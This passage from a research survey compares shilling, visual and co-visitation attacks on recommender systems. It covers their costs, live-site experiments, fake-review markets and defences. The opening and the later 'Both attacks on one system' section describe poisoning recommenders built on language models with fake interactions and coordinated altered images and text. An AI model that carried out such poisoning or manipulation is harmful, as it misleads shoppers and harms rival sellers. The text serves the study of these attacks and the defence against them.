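Many newer recommenders are multimodal, meaning that they use an item's description as well as its photo. Altering only the photo may then achieve less, because the two contradict each other. If the photo resembles running shoes to the network but the text describes socks, the combined representation may move only part of the way toward running shoes. *VenomRec* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that in recommenders built on large language models that process both text and pictures, agreement between the two often weakens attacks that use only fake interactions or alter only one of them.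 But an attacker who changes the text and the photo together, so that both suggest the same thing, can reliably steer the combined representation.

*Band Together* (2026) deals with a similar problem for attacks after training. The changes to the photo and the text that would each raise the score most can work against each other, so the paper's method aligns the two gradients before altering the photo or text. The paper uses these stronger attacks to train a recommender to resist them.

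*AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines altered pictures with fake user interactions to attack visually-aware recommenders. Its attacker needs accounts as well as control of a photo, whereas an attacker who changes the photo and the text may need no accounts. A seller usually writes the product description too, so changing both should require no more access to the site than changing the photo alone, although the attacker also has to know how the recommender processes text.

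## How do the resources of shilling and visual attacks compare?

In the visual attack by Cohen and colleagues, the attacker opens accounts, gives them shopping histories and reads the recommendations they receive. Some shilling attackers do the same, although Cohen and colleagues call the resources of the two attacks "entirely different". The table rates eight resources for each attack. A resource is "needed" if no version of the attack works without it, "helpful" if some versions use it or gain from it, and "useless" if it adds nothing.

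| Resource | Shilling attack | Visual attack |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Helpful: saves some accounts | Helpful: attackers who can read the parameters do far better, and most versions need the site's image network |
| Ratings from many users | Helpful: better fake profiles | Helpful: a few versions learn shoppers' tastes from them |
| History of one person or group | Helpful: the attacker can aim at them | Helpful: an attack on one person depends on it |
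| Accounts | Needed: at least one | Helpful: single-upload versions use none |
| Feedback events | Needed | Helpful: they give the attacker's accounts a history |
| Image uploads | Useless, unless the site learns from pictures | Needed: from one to over a thousand |
| Visible outputs | Helpful: material for a surrogate model | Helpful: they guide the changes to the photo |
| Control of the item's listing | Useless | Needed, unless the site also learns from customers' photos |

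Six of the eight resources are of some use to both attacks. The other two, uploads and control of the listing, both amount to the right to change the item's picture. Calling the two attacks' resources "entirely different" is therefore too strong, but shilling has no counterpart to the trade-off Cohen and colleagues measured between the number of uploads, the visible damage to the photo and the attack's effect.

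### Accounts for writing and accounts for reading

A shilling attack works because the site trains on the feedback that the attacker's accounts leave. In the visual attack, the attacker uses the accounts mostly to see how the site responds to each version of the photo. If a site excluded the attacker's accounts from training but still gave them recommendations, shilling would fail but the visual attack would still work.

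The two uses overlap, though. The shilling attackers in *Reverse Attack* collect up to 100,000 lists of recommendations before they inject anything, and on some sites each list requires an account. Conversely, one of Cohen and colleagues' helper accounts has a history that contains only the product they are promoting, so it looks the same to the site as a one-item shilling profile. If the model were retrained, that interaction would help the product, but it would matter only if the product had very few genuine interactions.

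A visual attack can use more accounts than a shilling attack. Cohen and colleagues' visual attack used 200 accounts to reach the general population on a dataset with 127,055 users, or 0.16% of them. *IndirectAD* limits its shilling attacker to 0.1%, which would allow 127 accounts on the same dataset, and Huang and Li's shilling attack used a single account.

### Knowing what people like

Cohen and colleagues took their idea of a segment from the shilling literature. Both their attack and IndirectAD did better with similar users than with a mixed group.

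The attacker in *AUV-Fusion* alters product photos and creates no fake users. The attacker sees the genuine histories of 10% of users and the photos of the items in them, but does not know the recommender or its image network. The attacker learns numerical descriptions of users' tastes from the histories. A small neural network uses these to compute a change to a compressed version of the product photo, and a diffusion model rebuilds the photo with that change.

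On Amazon menswear with VBPR, the altered photos put new items in the top 20 for 4.5% of users, or about 1,540 people. The best image-only attack, which copies the visual style of popular items, did so for 1.2%, or about 410. On Tradesy, both attacks reached 1.4% of users.

Two further results suggest that the site's own histories contributed less than the gap on menswear implies. The hit ratio was still 2.3% when the researchers passed the photo through the diffusion model without the change derived from users' tastes, so about half of the final figure didn't depend on anybody's history. The attack also reached 4.3% on Amazon when trained on Tradesy, almost as much as with Amazon's own data. An attacker who knows how clothes shoppers behave in general may therefore not need data on the target shop's customers.

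### A worked comparison

The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between Cohen and colleagues' attack on the general population, where the attacker sees only the top 1% of the rankings, and IndirectAD on Amazon Books with ten accounts. Both papers report top-20 hit ratios. The numbers of people are calculated from the hit ratios and group sizes.

| | Visual attack, everybody | IndirectAD, random third of users | IndirectAD, similar users |
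|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 127,055 | about 7,300 | about 1,050 |
| Items in the catalogue | 455,412 | 20,679 | 20,679 |
| Accounts | at least 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Image uploads | up to 1,280 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-20 hit ratio | about 1.6% | 0.40% | 1.14% |
| People reached | about 2,030 | about 29 | about 12 |
| People reached per account | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The visual attack leads on both hit ratio and people per account, but this leaves out the cost of the uploads. Let an account cost $a$ and an upload cost $p$. The visual attack costs $200a+1{,}280p$ for about 2,030 people, which is roughly $0.10a+0.63p$ per person. IndirectAD with random users costs $10a$ for 29 people, or $0.34a$ per person. Setting the two equal gives

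$$p=\frac{0.34a-0.10a}{0.63}\approx 0.38a$$

The visual attack therefore needs fewer resources per person if an upload takes less than about two-fifths of the resources of an account. Against IndirectAD with similar users, it needs fewer as long as an upload takes less than about 1.2 times the resources of an account. In a repeat of the random-user test, IndirectAD's hit ratio was 0.74% instead of 0.40%, which would lower the break-even point to 0.14 times the resources of an account. Where each upload means an hour's wait and accounts are easy to open, the shilling attack could well need fewer resources.

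Nor do the figures allow a ranking of the two attacks at equal cost, for several reasons:

- The clothing catalogue is 22 times as large as the book catalogue, so a place in the top 20 is much harder to win. But people choose clothes by their looks, which favours an attack on photos.
- The recommenders differ. WRMF, which IndirectAD attacked, doesn't use photos at all, so the visual attack would have no effect on it. VBPR learns from feedback as well as photos, so IndirectAD could be tried on it, but the paper doesn't include that test.
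- Twenty places are about 0.1% of the book catalogue and 0.004% of the clothing catalogue. The length of the list matters a lot: with random users, IndirectAD's hit ratio on its three recommenders was about 0.2% for lists of ten and 0.7% to 0.8% for lists of 50.
- Cohen and colleagues promoted random items, whereas the IndirectAD figures are for fairly popular books, between the 75th and 95th percentiles. For the least popular half of books, IndirectAD reached only 0.15% of random users. Weighting its results by the share of books in each popularity group gives about 0.23% for a random book.
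- The attackers know different things. One has the site's image network and sees thousands of places in each ranking, and the other has half of the users' histories. Neither kind of access has an obvious price in accounts or uploads.

The third and fourth points probably make IndirectAD look stronger than it would under Cohen and colleagues' conditions, and the first could make it look stronger or weaker. A fair test would need one dataset with photos, one recommender that uses them, and the same target items for both attacks.

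### Differences that the resources don't show

On a site that takes its photos from sellers, only someone who supplies an item's picture can mount a visual attack, while anyone who can open accounts, including a competitor or a fan, can mount a shilling attack. The difference matters most for attacks that do harm. A shilling attacker can nuke a rival's product or, as *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) adds, vandalize the recommendations at random, making them less useful to everybody. A seller who changes their own photo can do little of this. As Cohen and colleagues note, pushing one item leaves the scores of other items unchanged, so a rival can lose at most one place in a list to each item the seller pushes.

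A visual attack is easier to aim at one person than a shilling attack. Cohen and colleagues compare this to personal advertising and suggest that an attacker might target an opinion leader. According to Lin and colleagues, changing one user's recommendations by shilling takes many related fake interactions, which can affect other users and make the attack easier to detect. Altering a photo also has side effects, because everyone sees the same photo and the change alters the item's score for people the attacker wasn't targeting.

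An altered photo can also take effect sooner than fake feedback because the site doesn't have to retrain its model first. But an attacker who observes the site's response needs accounts that receive personalized recommendations, and a model such as VBPR has no taste vector for a new account until it fits one. This attacker therefore has to wait once for the model to fit the accounts, and then for each uploaded photo to take effect. Attacks that upload a photo only once don't have to wait for accounts.

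*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) classifies malicious pictures and text, like fake interactions, as data poisoning. This fits when the site trains on the altered pictures.

Researchers disagree about how well shilling works on new items. Cohen and colleagues say it can be highly effective for items with little feedback, as the dilution formula predicts. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, argue that new items have no interactions to poison, so attacks on content are the more immediate threat. Both can be right, because sites rank new items in different ways. If a site scores a new video only from its cover, title and frames, fake clicks cannot help until the video has enough feedback to count as established. If the site uses ratings from the start, the first few fake ratings have the most influence.

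Wang and colleagues tested a creator who controls no other accounts and wants to show a new video to people with no interest in its subject. The creator adds a caption or sticker to the cover, recolours or crops it, and adds hashtags to the title. Because these edits are visible, they survive the platform's compression and rescaling, which removed nearly all the effect of a pixel attack. On one recommender, the share of the audience with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. The average rise in the ranking was 32.0 percentile points, or about a third of the catalogue.

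Knowing the audience helped surprisingly little. The search gained 32.0 points with the audience's favourite topics and 25.7 with random words. The creator in these experiments could test 200 edits against the recommender's scores for 500 people, which Wang and colleagues say real creators can rarely do. Without that access, an edit chosen on a surrogate model still gained 24.0 points, so here too an attack planned on a surrogate worked on a model the attacker couldn't query.

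Visual attacks are less effective where pictures matter little, although Cohen and colleagues' attack with full ranks was still about half as effective on electronics as on clothing. Shilling relies on fake feedback, so it remains possible even on sites that ignore pictures.

### Both attacks on one system

Guan and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same recommender, VIP5, which is built on the language model T5 and reads items' text and pictures as well as users' histories. The attacker controls 0.1% of users (39 accounts in the clothing data, 36 in sports and 19 in toys) and promotes items from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. The site then fine-tunes the model on data that includes these users' contributions.

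The table shows the share of test users whose top 20 recommendations included the target item. Each figure is for the best attack of its kind, out of three that use only fake interactions and two that alter images (Liu and Larson's insider and expert methods). Every figure was zero before the attacks.

| Data | Fake interactions, smaller model | Altered images, smaller model | Fake interactions, larger model | Altered images, larger model |
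|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 13.3% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 26.1% |
| Sports | 11.9% | 16.5% | 26.2% | 15.2% |
| Toys | 9.2% | 32.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% |

Shilling and visual attacks each won three of the six comparisons. On all three datasets, the winner changed with the size of the model, so an outside attacker who didn't know the size could not have predicted which kind to use. Each result is also the best of several attacks, picked after the fact. This makes both kinds look stronger and slightly favours shilling, which had three attempts to the visual attacks' two. On the smaller model, every one of these attacks put the target in the top five for fewer than 2% of users.

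The image attacks in this experiment were allowed the same number of controlled users and also worked by influencing training. The results therefore don't cover a seller who only changes the photo on a listing, the case where a visual attack most reduces the number of accounts needed.

Guan and colleagues also combined the two. Their fake interactions put the target in the same histories as bestsellers from its category, much like a bandwagon attack. They then added altered images, altered text and finally a method that adjusts images and text together. These are the results for clothing on the smaller model:

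| What the attacker changes | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 1.4% | 26.7% |
| Interactions and images | 3.5% | 41.7% |
| Interactions, images and text | 7.2% | 56.2% |
| The same three, with images and text adjusted together | 11.6% | 71.7% |

Adding images to the fake interactions raised the top-20 figure by 15 percentage points and more than doubled the top-five figure. The series has no images-only attack, so it's hard to say whether the two strengthen each other or their effects simply add up. The best separate image attack on the same data reached 12.5%. Adding that to the 26.7% from interactions gives 39.2%, close to the 41.7% for the combination, so the effects seem to mostly add up, at least in the top 20.

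An attacker who controlled the content still needed accounts. With the full method, the share of users with the target in their top five was about 3% when the attacker controlled 0.05% of users, 11.6% at 0.1% and 85% at 0.7%. Increasing the accounts sevenfold, from 0.1% to 0.7%, raised that share about sevenfold, with no sign of diminishing returns in this range.

The image part of the attack is less realistic than the rest. Guan and colleagues' method changes the numbers that a public network had already extracted to represent parts of the picture, instead of the pixels. A real attacker would have to find a photo that produces those numbers and still looks normal. Cohen and colleagues had criticised earlier work for similarly assuming that an attacker can change the recommender's internal representation of an image.

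## What resources do attackers have on real platforms?

Laboratory studies fix the attacker's budget in advance, often at 1% of users. On a live site, the budget depends on what accounts and reviews cost, how long they survive and how much information the site exposes. Two research teams attacked live sites to find out what resources an attack needs. Other evidence comes from the market for fake reviews and from platforms' own figures.

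### Changing a genuine user's history

Xing, Meng and colleagues influenced recommendations without fake users in *Take This Personally* (2013). When somebody visits the attacker's web page, it makes their browser send requests to a service such as YouTube, which records them as videos watched or searches made. The service then tailors its recommendations to the altered history. The attack is limited by the number of people who visit the page, a resource that the laboratory budgets don't include.

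On YouTube, the researchers first promoted videos from 100 popular channels to new accounts. The promoted videos took both personalised places in the suggestion list beside each of 114 test videos. The researchers then uploaded two short videos and had volunteers watch them one after the other. The first got 65 views and the second 68. After that, adding the first video to a new account's history was enough to make YouTube suggest the second.

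New accounts are easy to influence because their histories contain only what the attacker adds. Of 22 volunteers with long histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside all three videos they chose to watch. Longer histories generally gave more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 viewed videos still showed a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

Xing and colleagues used the same approach on Google's search results and Amazon's home page:

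| Service | Added to the history | Items promoted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, short-term | 1 to 3 search terms | 846 pages ranked 2nd to 10th | 44% moved up |
| Google, short-term | 1 to 3 search terms | 1,290 pages ranked 11th to 30th | 28% reached the top ten |
| Google, lasting | 25 search terms | 4,959 pages ranked 2nd to 10th | 17% moved up |
| Google, lasting | 25 search terms | 11,020 pages ranked 11th to 30th | Under 1% reached the top ten |
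| Amazon | A product view or a search | 3,200 bestsellers | About 78% appeared on the home page |

The short-term effect on Google faded after ten minutes or four searches. On Amazon, obscure products were harder to promote than bestsellers, probably because few people had bought them together with anything else.

Xing and colleagues limited their experiments, though they don't discuss ethics separately. They mostly attacked their own accounts, promoted only one moderately popular channel to the volunteers to spare them inconvenience, and did not alter Amazon purchase histories. They write that each service could block these attacks with relatively simple steps, so the results don't show that the attacks would still work.

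### The count a pair of items has to exceed

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai attacked the data behind lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site counts a co-visit when somebody visits two items, usually in the same session. The attacker picks an anchor item and makes many fake co-visits to it and the target item, until the target appears in the anchor's list.

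The site ranks items by their similarity to the anchor. In YouTube's published version, the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is their number of co-visits divided by the product of their total visits:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}$$

Suppose the target $t$ has $w_t$ visits, of which $w_{jt}$ are co-visits with anchor $j$. The last item on the anchor's list, $k$, has $w_k$ visits, of which $w_{jk}$ are co-visits with the anchor. If the attacker adds $m$ fake co-visits, the target's total visits also rise by $m$. The anchor's own visits cancel out, and the target displaces item $k$ when

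$$\frac{w_{jt}+m}{w_t+m}>\frac{w_{jk}}{w_k}$$

The target therefore needs a larger share of its visits to come with the anchor than item $k$ has. Writing $r$ for item $k$'s share and solving for $m$ gives

$$m>\frac{r\,w_t-w_{jt}}{1-r}$$

If item $k$ has 10,000 visits and 500 of them are co-visits with the anchor, $r$ is 0.05. To exceed that ratio, a target with no co-visits with the anchor needs 53 fake ones if it has 1,000 visits and 527 if it has 10,000, because genuine activity dilutes fake co-visits as it does fake ratings.

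By this formula, a video with no visits would need only one. YouTube's published method therefore excludes items below a minimum number of views, which the attacker must also reach. Yang and colleagues assumed a minimum of 500 in their simulations. But a video with 68 views was not excluded in Xing and colleagues' test, so any minimum YouTube applied there must have been much lower.

The formula covers one anchor at a time, but a fake visit alongside one anchor adds to the target's total and so lowers its share with every other anchor. If a new video gets equal numbers of fake co-visits with 200 anchors, each anchor accounts for at most 0.5% of its visits. The video can then displace only items with a smaller share. An attacker who wants the video to appear on many lists therefore has to choose anchors whose lists are easy to enter.

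### Three weeks of fake visits

Yang and colleagues spent about a week estimating what the sites kept hidden and then attacked five of them for three weeks from a single computer. On each site, they picked 20 random items to promote and 20 to demote.

| Site | What the attacker could see | Fake co-visits per 12 hours | Average result for a promoted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Lists and view counts | 2,400 | On the lists of more than 200 videos |
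| eBay | Lists | 2,400 | On fewer lists than on YouTube |
| Amazon | Lists | 3,000 | On the lists of some little-sold products |
| Yelp | Lists | 3,000 | On the lists of more than 20 restaurants |
| LinkedIn | Lists | Not reported | On about 15 more people's lists |

Over three weeks, these rates come to about 100,000 co-visits on YouTube and 126,000 on Amazon. The paper is unclear about whether the limit applied to each item or to all 40 together. If it applied to all 40 together, each item got about 2,500 co-visits on YouTube. Otherwise, the attack was 40 times as large.

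The YouTube anchors that listed a promoted video had more than 600,000 views in total, or about 3,000 each. These are past views of the anchors, not people who saw the promoted video, and the researchers didn't measure how many viewers clicked on it. They left out videos with over a million views because attacking them would have taken more computing power than they had.

These attacks needed few accounts. Yang and colleagues used ten fake accounts on eBay, which gave far more weight to visits by registered users, and five accounts belonging to real people on LinkedIn. Having to buy products was a much tighter limit. Amazon showed the view-based list only for products with few recent sales and otherwise showed a list based on what people buy together. Yang and colleagues didn't attack the purchase-based list because they would have had to buy the products.

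Demoting an item took more co-visits than promoting one, because the attacker has to lift several other items above it.

Yang and colleagues argue that they couldn't have obtained these results without affecting the real sites. To limit the harm, they kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies, and they confirmed that the study was exempt from ethics review. For a test of personalised recommendations on YouTube, they used 25 of their own accounts as the victims. Their discussion of risks covers the companies and the users who might see a promoted item, but doesn't mention the owners of the items they demoted, who could have lost customers.

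The researchers also doubted whether their results would apply to the neural recommender that Google had recently described for YouTube. The experiments therefore show that these five sites were vulnerable at the time, but they provide little evidence of how many events an attack on a current recommender would need.

### What a fake five-star review costs

An attacker who needs purchases can pay customers to make them. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. In 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. These counts include duplicates because sellers and reviewers join several groups.

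The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged \$6.24. The seller's net cost for one review is

$$\text{cost}=P\,(1-g+t+F+c)+\text{commission}$$

where $P$ is the price, $g$ is the seller's margin as a share of the price, $t$ is sales tax (about 6.6%), $F$ is the payment fee (2.9%) and $c$ is Amazon's cut (usually 8% or 15%). A genuine sale earns the seller $P(g-c)$.

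If a \$25 product costs \$15 to make and Amazon takes 8% of the price, each genuine sale earns the seller \$8. A fake review costs about \$19.40, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost. If the product costs \$20 to make, the review costs \$24.40 and each sale earns \$3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Products that cost little to make therefore gain the most from fake reviews.

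If this price replaces the invented \$5 per rating in the earlier profit calculation and an extra star is still worth \$1,000, attacking an item stops being profitable at about 100 genuine ratings instead of 400. Yet a quarter of the products for which He and colleagues saw sellers buying reviews already had 167 or more. An extra star may be worth much more than \$1,000 to these sellers, or they may want something other than a higher average, such as recent reviews or a better place in search results.

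He and colleagues followed about 1,500 of these products. After a seller started buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars before falling back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews may not explain the whole increase.

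To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started buying reviews around that time, and so gained almost nothing, with products whose sellers had bought at other times. A lower sales rank means more sales, and the second group's rank was about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. The paper gives 45.5%, which is how much higher the first group's rank was than the second's.

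The study is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, but it doesn't show that they changed what a recommender suggested. Five-star reviews also persuade the shoppers who read them, and the study measured products' positions in search results, not in recommendations.

Each product also gained only a handful of extra reviews a week, whereas Williams's average attack, a laboratory experiment, used about 2,400 ratings. However, sellers recruited only people who had written reviews before, so each paid review came from an account with a plausible history, which a shilling attacker would otherwise have to invent. The seller can't choose what else is in that history, so it may not connect the product to the right customers.

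### What accounts, views and streams cost

Where a site doesn't require a purchase, an attacker mainly needs accounts. Most platforms confirm a new account by texting a code, and an underground market sells access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of the daily price of this access for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying an account in the year to July 2025 cost an average of \$0.12 for Amazon, \$0.11 for TikTok and \$0.10 for Instagram. The average across platforms was \$4.93 in Japan, \$0.26 in the US and \$0.10 in the UK.

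At the Amazon price, 10,000 accounts, or 1% of a platform with a million users, would cost about \$1,200, so registration fees alone are a weak reason to doubt that shilling could work on a large platform. But buyers get only a verification code for that price, and the code doesn't always work. The researchers succeeded in verifying fake US Facebook accounts 21% of the time with one provider and over 90% with another. If buyers also pay for failed attempts, the average US price of \$0.26 rises to about \$1.24 per working account with the first provider and at most \$0.29 with the second.

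A new account also has no history, so the attacker has to keep it open long enough to build one. One paid review of the \$25 product costs about 160 times as much as one Amazon verification. The cost of a shilling attack therefore depends far more on whether the recommender counts purchases or clicks than on the number of accounts.

Fake views are cheap. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. Those 90,000 views are nearly as many events as Yang and colleagues generated on YouTube in three weeks. But bulk views of one post don't link it to chosen anchors, so they could raise its popularity without getting it onto related-item lists.

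In 2024 the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, published the results of a test in which it bought fake engagement on social media. Most platforms struggled to remove the fake accounts. X did comparatively well and removed half of those the researchers had identified. The test does not show whether the accounts' activity affected anyone's recommendations.

Music streaming has fraud on a larger scale. The streaming service Deezer reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of all streams, so their fraudulent streams would be at most about 2.6% of the total. The purpose is probably to collect royalties, which grow with the number of plays, because Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations. But an attacker on a music recommender would also need to generate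 fake streams in bulk, and the fraud on Deezer shows that this is possible.

### What platforms' own figures show

Amazon blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023 (Amazon, 2024). For 2025, it reports blocking "hundreds of millions" before they appeared, and says its legal action led to the closure of more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews and scams. "Hundreds of millions" is too vague to show whether the number of blocked reviews rose or fell.

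NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* reports that 2.7 million of the 31.1 million reviews submitted that year were fake, more than twice the number detected in 2022. Tripadvisor's detection also improved, so the rise doesn't prove that people submitted twice as many fakes.

Tripadvisor (2025) attributes 54% of review fraud in 2024 to owners, employees and others connected with a business who praised it themselves. It also linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed to businesses that rewarded their staff for positive reviews. A hotel's staff already have phones, accounts and perhaps some travel history, so they don't need to buy accounts. But a hotel has a limited number of staff, and they can promote only the place where they work.

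These totals count reviews that the platforms caught, so they leave out undetected fakes. Reviews that Amazon blocks before they appear probably never reach shoppers. The totals also don't show how many fakes any one product received, which determines whether its ranking moves.

Reviews can affect a recommender before they are removed. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products that He and colleagues followed, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared. Half of the sellers' recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. A recommender that retrained every day or week would have learned from many of these reviews before they disappeared.

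### How much platforms reveal

Both teams that attacked live sites used a paper by YouTube's engineers to learn how its recommender worked. Yang and colleagues also used a paper describing Amazon's method. Google hadn't published the details of its personalised search, so Xing and colleagues relied on earlier research and their own tests. In the terms used for laboratory attacks, an attacker who has read a company's paper knows the type of model but not its parameters.

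Yang and colleagues simulated attackers with different levels of knowledge. One had the full table of co-visits, which only an insider would have, and another had only the public recommendation lists. With 5,000 fake co-visits each, the second attacker achieved almost a third of the first one's effect. An attacker with exact view counts, which YouTube published, knows more than the second but less than the first. When the simulated site showed view counts only in ranges of 2,000, the attacks that relied on these counts lost about 40% of their effect.

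The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. A 2019 EU regulation had already required marketplaces to explain their rankings to sellers, but it exempted information that would let someone harm consumers by manipulating search results. An attacker can learn from these explanations that purchases count for more than clicks, but not by how much.

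An attacker can learn more from published code. In 2023 Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code, but not the training data or the model's weights. An attacker could use such code to choose a surrogate model of the right type. In laboratory experiments, choosing the right type increased the gain from ordinary planned attacks by about a quarter, so the code would help, but probably less than having more accounts.

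### Uploading photos to a live shop

Cohen and colleagues, and Liu and Larson, tested their image attacks on datasets rather than live shops, so their results don't show how a shop would respond to repeated uploads of altered photos. Sellers on sites such as Amazon can upload pictures without extra accounts or purchases. But Amazon says its automated systems scan billions of attempted changes to product pages every day for signs of abuse, and hundreds of new photos for one product might well stand out.

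Time could be an even tighter limit. Yang and colleagues' fake visits took 24 to 48 hours to change recommendations. If new photos took as long to affect rankings, the 640 uploads in Cohen and colleagues' main experiment, made one after another, would take between 21 months and three and a half years. But a site may process photos much faster than visits.

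## How do defences change what an attacker must spend?

A site that lets anyone open an account or upload a photo can't keep every attacker out, but it can make attacks more expensive. Some defences raise the price of an account or limit each account's effect, and others withhold information attackers use to plan. Most of them also affect genuine customers, which is a drawback for the site. *Robust Recommender System* (2023), a survey, sorts the defences against malicious data into fraud detection, adversarial training (training the model on deliberately altered data) and certifiable training, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

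### Detection puts a ceiling on the effect

Researchers describe the contest between attack and detection with an impact curve, which plots an attack's effect against its size. An efficient attack's curve rises steeply, but its fake profiles share patterns that a detector can learn. An inefficient attack's profiles are harder to tell from real ones, but the attacker needs many of them, and ordinary monitoring will detect a surge of ratings for one item. Both kinds of attack become detectable at some size, and the height of the curve at that point is the most the attacker can achieve. Better detection lowers this limit but doesn't reduce it to zero.

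The dilution formula gives the most an attacker can raise an item's average without setting off a simple alarm. Suppose a site investigates any item that receives more than 25 new top ratings in a short time. An item with 100 genuine ratings that average 3 can then gain at most 0.40 stars unnoticed, but an item with ten can gain 1.43. If the alarm instead goes off when the new ratings exceed a quarter of the existing ones, the limit is 0.40 stars for both. New items are still the hardest to protect this way, because an item with ten ratings would set off the alarm at its third new rating, which could happen to any new book that gets a good review.

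Detectors that examine accounts instead of items can do very well against an attack they were trained on. Williams and colleagues built one for the segment attack that uses two measures. The first is the gap between the average of a user's highest ratings and the average of the rest. For a segment profile, which contains only 5s and 1s, this gap is 4 points, the largest possible. The second adds up how far each rating is from the item's average, giving more weight to items with few ratings.

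In a test on the 943-person film dataset, a decision tree trained on these measures caught all nine fake users pushing films to horror fans and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7 genuine users. Its training data contained segment attacks on a different group of fans, so it hadn't simply memorised the films. It had still seen only one type of attack, and Williams (2006) later explored the weaknesses of detectors trained this way.

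The low filler ratings that create the gap this detector looks for also make the segment attack work on item-based systems. Williams and colleagues expect detection to push attackers towards less biased profiles. Because these have less effect, attackers would need more of them and would become conspicuous again.

A low error rate can still hurt many people on a large site. At 0.7 mistakes per 943 users, a site with a million users would flag about 740 genuine accounts. That may be acceptable if the detector also catches 10,000 fake ones. But if an attacker runs only 500, the number *IndirectAD* aims for, about 60% of the flagged accounts would be genuine even if the detector caught every fake.

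Detection also raises what an attacker pays for each fake rating that reaches the recommender. If the site removes a share $d$ of the fake ratings before the recommender learns from them, each remaining one costs $c/(1-d)$ instead of $c$. In the earlier profit calculation with invented prices, an attack stopped being profitable once an item had 400 genuine ratings. Removing half the fakes would lower that threshold to 200, and removing 90% would lower it to 40. Late removal, like Amazon's deletion of the reviews that He and colleagues tracked, protects the recommender much less.

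A detector can make real users' profiles more useful to attackers, because copies of those profiles are the hardest fakes to catch, as Aiolli and colleagues' tests showed. Copying needs complete profiles, so a site that uses a detector has a reason to stop displaying each reviewer's full history.

### Making every account earn its influence

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* presents the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that limits how much any account can affect recommendations until its ratings have proved useful. Unlike a detector, it does not have to decide which accounts are fake. It makes recommendations for a target, either one user or a group that receives the same recommendations, and records how much each rater's opinion changed the prediction for an item. When the target later rates that item, the rater gains influence if the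 change improved the prediction and loses influence if the change worsened it.

Each account starts with a small allowance of $c/n$. The harm it can do is never more than the good it has already done plus this allowance. An attacker with $n$ accounts can therefore do at most

$$n\times\frac{c}{n}=c$$

of net damage, measured as the increase in prediction error over all items. Suppose a site chooses $c=1$ and $n=100$, so that each account starts with 0.01. An account that has improved predictions by 0.20 can then do 0.21 of damage, but its net damage is still only 0.01. The attacker has to pay for influence with honest, useful ratings, and a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

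Genuine newcomers start with the same tiny allowance, so the system ignores some of what they know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each genuine rater is at most of the order of $\log(n/c)$. The logarithm favours the defender. With $c=1$, raising $n$ from 100 to 10,000 forces the attacker to use a hundred times as many accounts to do the same damage, while the bound on lost information only doubles ($\ln 100$ is 4.6 and $\ln 10{,}000$ is 9.2).

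They also prove that no other algorithm can do fundamentally better. Early on, an informed rater and a random guesser look alike, so any system that limits the guesser must often limit the informed rater too. A recommender that could withstand unlimited fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everything genuine users tell it. The price of an account still matters because the site has to guess how many an attacker can afford. At the average price of \$0.12 for verifying an Amazon account, guarding against an attacker with \$1,200 means setting $n$ at about 10,000.

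The guarantee is weaker for a single product, because the cap applies to the total harm across all items and an attacker can direct all of it at one. The cap also covers only a rating's immediate effect, and a fake rating can do further harm by distorting later predictions. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious threat in recommenders than in the prediction markets that inspired their method, because attackers can easily work out how a well-known algorithm will react.

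### Algorithms that learn whom to ignore

The choice of algorithm also affects how much influence fake accounts have. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) compares nearest-neighbour methods with a class it calls linear. A linear method learns a probability distribution over users' tastes. If some accounts are fake, this distribution is a weighted mixture of the one it would have learned from the genuine users alone and the one it would have learned from the fakes alone. As a genuine user rates more products, it becomes clearer which part of the mixture describes her, and the fakes have less influence on the predictions made for her.

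Let $f$ be the fake accounts' share of all accounts and $h$ the number of products Alice has rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distortion $D$ of her predictions (a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) satisfies

$$D\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2h}\ln\frac{1}{1-f}}$$

The bound holds for any fake ratings, even if the attackers cooperate and know the algorithm and all the genuine data. In Yan and Van Roy's example, a site predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time. If 10% of its data is fake, it can keep at least 75% accuracy by asking new users to rate 21 products before it recommends anything.

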